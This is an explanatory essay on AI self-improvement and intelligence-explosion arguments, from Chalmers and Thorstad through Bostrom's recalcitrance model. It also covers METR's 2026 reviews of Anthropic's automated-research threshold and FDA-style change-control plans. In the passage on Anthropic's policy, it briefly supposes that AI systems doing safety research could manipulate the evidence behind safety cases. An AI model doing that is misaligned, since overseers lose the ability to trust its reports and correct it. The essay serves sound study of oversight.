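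Another approach uses evidence from outside the companies. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. Developers can't redact these records or choose what goes into them. But the records reflect AI's effect on everyone who uses it. The number of discoveries can rise because mathematicians have started to use last year's models, even if the companies are building new models no faster than before. The records also omit any discovery that a company keeps to itself.

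## Deciding who has to prove what

METR spent more than two months with Anthropic's internal data and still could not establish how much of the company's acceleration AI had caused. When the evidence leaves a claim open like this, the verdict depends on who had to prove it. A developer who claims that a change made a system better has to show a gain. If the developer instead claims that self-improvement is too weak to be dangerous, it has to show that any gain is small, and failing to demonstrate a gain does not show that.

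Suppose a laboratory tests an agent that has rewritten itself and estimates that its research ability rose by 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +7. The laboratory can't claim an improvement, because the true gain may be zero or negative. If it has promised stronger safeguards when a rewrite adds 5 points, it can't claim to be below that limit either, because the interval includes 5. A smaller test would have given an even wider interval, so if "no significant gain" counted as proof of safety, a laboratory could prove safety more easily by running a smaller test.

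AIDE²'s inconclusive ignition test left both claims open in this way. METR had the same difficulty in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were too easy to set one. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also based that judgement on the trend in earlier models, some poor choices Mythos 5 made on an open-ended research task, and a little information from Anthropic.

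### Chalmers and the proportionality premise

The most ambitious claim about danger is that self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's argument into three premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

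1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. AI will lead to AI+, within decades.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++, within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop the research. The third premise also depends on the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 73rd successor is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. If each gain is half the one before, the total soon levels off, as in the series with k = 0.5.

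Chalmers thought that attacking this premise was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and later regretted how few of his 27 commentators had done so. Returns might diminish, intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

An objection to the idea of general intelligence weakens Chalmers's argument less. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) explains that he needs only some capacity, such as skill at AI research, that amplifies itself and goes along with other abilities people care about.

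### Past growth or the structure of the process

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated what kind of evidence could support such a premise. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from past growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. He expected any new era to resemble the earlier ones, with many small innovations spreading through the whole economy and no single project getting far ahead of the rest.

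Yudkowsky replied that all of this growth came from roughly the same human brain. A machine that redesigns its own thinking would change something that stayed constant throughout Hanson's data, so the old curves may not apply. In the same way, extrapolating from evolution before humans existed would not have predicted cities.

People can check Hanson's method against data, while a persuasive story about structure is easy to construct and hard to test. But extrapolation also requires choosing which past data to use, and it can predict rapid change. The two transitions in Hanson's series sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 67, and another of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether one project could speed up growth enormously by itself than about whether such a speedup was possible.

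### Thorstad's case for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the burden of proof falls on those who predict an intelligence explosion, and that they have not met it. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing, as the hypothesis requires, until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years.

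Rapid growth often slows down. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to decades of accelerating growth, predicted an infinite population by 2026.

Thorstad gives five reasons to expect something similar for AI:

- An explosion is improbable to begin with, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
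- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the algorithm is only ten times as fast.
- Energy, capital and the laws of physics limit computer hardware.
- Performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings.

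Chalmers supports proportionality with the example of Alan Turing, whose design abilities were supposedly a little above average but led to the computer. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divides the design effort applied to a system, which he calls optimisation power, by the system's resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance:

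rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

If the system does its own design work and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, the result depends on recalcitrance.

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Growth |
|---|---|
| Halves | Reaches infinity in a finite time |
| Stays the same | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Doubles | Adds the same amount each year |

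Bostrom argued for the first row partly from Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every 18 months or so. If capacity doubles at that rate with constant effort, improvement must be getting easier. But the effort was not constant, and there is evidence that recalcitrance rose. Thorstad cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more.

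### Replies to Thorstad

Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, as the model of software research showed and as Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also argued in 2023. In Bostrom's formula, even if recalcitrance doubles each time intelligence doubles, growth will still explode if optimisation power rises eightfold with each doubling, perhaps because the system also pays for many more copies of itself. Thorstad can accept this, since he offers diminishing returns as a reason for doubt, not as proof. But the dispute is then over how fast recalcitrance and optimisation power grow relative to each other, and evidence about only one of them can't settle it.

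A second reply is that the claim Thorstad argues against is more extreme than it needs to be. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes relevant to safety in a short time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a mathematical reason for separating these possibilities. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero, but it can be faster than exponential without meeting that condition.

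This reply seems right, and Thorstad's own bottleneck example illustrates it. A process that can never run more than ten times as fast will not produce a singularity, but it could fit ten years of AI progress into one, leaving the people responsible for safeguards a tenth of the usual time. Thorstad addresses such moderate scenarios by saying that anyone who predicts a catastrophe without an explosion has to explain how slower, less powerful systems would gain so much control when people would have time to react. That is a fair demand of someone predicting human extinction, but it isn't evidence that a tenfold acceleration would be safe.

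### Which premises the 2026 evidence bears on

METR's finding bears most directly on the link between intelligence and design ability. If AI caused much of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration, then more capable models help to build their successors, and Chalmers no longer has to rely on the Turing example. Anthropic's case is also a harder test than Turing's, because by 2026 the field had used up many of its easy ideas. But it covers only about a year at one company, so it is still open to Thorstad's main objection to the Turing example, which is that a high rate of improvement at one moment doesn't show that the rate will last.

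The evidence on diminishing returns is weaker. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback was below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation depends on that condition much as Chalmers's argument depends on his premise. She also writes that AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress. No evidence from 2026 tests whether gains would continue through several orders of magnitude, or how close physical limits are.

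The evidence makes continued acceleration more credible but leaves the full explosion largely untested. How much the evidence should change someone's mind depends on how likely they thought an explosion was beforehand. Someone who gave an explosion a probability of 1 in 1,000, and then saw evidence 100 times as likely if one was coming as if it wasn't, should raise the probability to about 9%. They should still expect no explosion, though whether to prepare for one is a separate question.

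### The cost of being wrong

Let p be the probability that a danger is real. Let C be the cost of a needless precaution and M the cost of missing a real danger that the precaution would have prevented. Taking the precaution risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Going without it risks p × M. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when

p > C/(C + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the rule gives 50%. If M is 20 times C, it gives 1/21, or about 5%. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the same rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

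The threshold belongs to a particular precaution, so one danger can have several. In this invented example, missing the danger would cost 1,000 units.

| Precaution | Cost if needless | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a monthly record of progress | 1 | 0.1% |
| Delay a model for an outside review | 50 | 5% |
| Stop training larger models | 500 | 33% |

At a probability of 9%, the record and the review are worthwhile and the halt is not. This removes some of the apparent conflict between Chalmers and Thorstad, whose conclusions can both follow from the same low probability. Chalmers wrote that even a small chance of a singularity justifies thinking about how to influence the outcome, and such thinking takes few resources. Thorstad concludes that doubt about a singularity makes expensive or drastic responses less urgent. One of his examples is having one's brain preserved for later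 uploading, which would kill a living person.

The rule is easy to abuse by making M enormous. If a missed danger would mean a loss of a trillion units, even the halt becomes worthwhile at a probability of one in two billion, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small. M also depends on how well the precaution works. If it would prevent only half the loss, M is halved and the 5% threshold rises to about 9%. A halt at one company might prevent much less than half if its rivals carried on.

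### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

AI companies have written some of these decisions down in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and its July version counts the threshold for automated AI research as met in either of two cases:

- The company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
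- The company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that even greater acceleration seems likely.

The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. It must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. In the policy's example, computing and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes ninefold progress overall. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold progress in a year. If computing still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold.

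The second case requires only that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic would need much stronger evidence to advertise that its AI had doubled the pace of research. The lower standard makes sense for a warning because the acceleration might have gone much further by the time anyone had separated AI's contribution from that of hiring and extra chips.

The policy recommends that once a model crosses the threshold, its developer make "a strong argument" that neither outside attackers nor malicious employees could use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic adds that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind such arguments and could manipulate the evidence, so the standard of proof should be very high. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

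### A conclusion the evidence didn't support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed in May but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the survey's answer options were too coarse to show that the risk was small. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%. If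 a precaution is worthwhile when the chance is above 5%, those answers can't show that it is unnecessary. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, after which four clearly chose the lowest option and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. Even so, checking only the alarming answers corrects those that were mistakenly high but not those that were mistakenly low. The form also introduced the question by referring to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

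A larger problem was that the survey asked about full automation. METR thought progress might speed up enormously if AI carried out all the programming, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the direction of research. A convincing "no" would therefore not have ruled out the danger.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. This included its own tests and the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 having automated any dangerous field of research. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use to learn from.

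### A warning threshold at 1.97

By August the margin was much smaller. According to Benzinga, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and reported, with less confidence than before, that its models did not meet the threshold. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

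The estimate of 1.97 is so close to the threshold that the burden of proof decides the outcome. It isn't enough for critics to show that the company has crossed the threshold, or for the company to show that it hasn't. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 is just as inconclusive.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning must come before the danger to be useful. For example, someone could put a 40% chance on the models having crossed the threshold and a 0.1% chance on a catastrophe.

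Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. One reason for caution is that the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period, and Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025. But under the policy's wording, Anthropic needs only to *expect* a doubled rate to meet the threshold, so it can't wait until the measurement is beyond dispute.

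A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic reworded this one in April 2026 and described the change as a clarification. The contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) list another update to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even then. A company can have good reasons to correct a poorly defined threshold, but it should also report the result under the old wording, just as the developer of the summary program should report scores under both standards.

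Who controls a review also matters. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the February report. It had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report. It used neither veto. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so people would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact confidential information, which is an improvement on a veto.

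### Approving changes to medical software

Medical regulators also oversee software that keeps changing, and they put the burden of proof on the developer before the change happens. In the United States, the developer of a device that uses AI can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes and how the developer will build and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time. Changes outside the plan generally require a new application.

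For example, the plan for a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might allow the developer to retrain it on images from new hospitals, provided it still detects at least 90% of cases in a specified test. The plan would not cover using the program to look for cancer.

A rule that checks every update can still let a program get steadily worse if it compares each version only with the one before. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem, known as *bio-creep*, in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). Suppose a new version may replace the old one if it is no more than 1 percentage point less accurate, a margin meant to allow for harmless variation. If every update is really half a point worse, each one can pass, and after 20 updates a program that began at 90% accuracy is down to 80%.

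Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the incumbent prevents most of this decline, because it limits the total permitted loss to 1 point rather than 1 point per update. Tests still sometimes give wrong results, so Feng and colleagues also designed approval policies that limit bad approvals over a series of updates. The Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget has a similar purpose.

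The developer of a program like the Darwin Gödel Machine can't list the program's changes in advance, because the program generates them as it runs. The developer could still decide beforehand which files the program may edit, which tests every version must pass, and which original version it must match. A laboratory would have to make its case for a model before staff began using it to build its successor. Approval at release would come too late, because staff may already be using the model that way.

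The FDA can also refuse approval, whereas Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have met its threshold. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.
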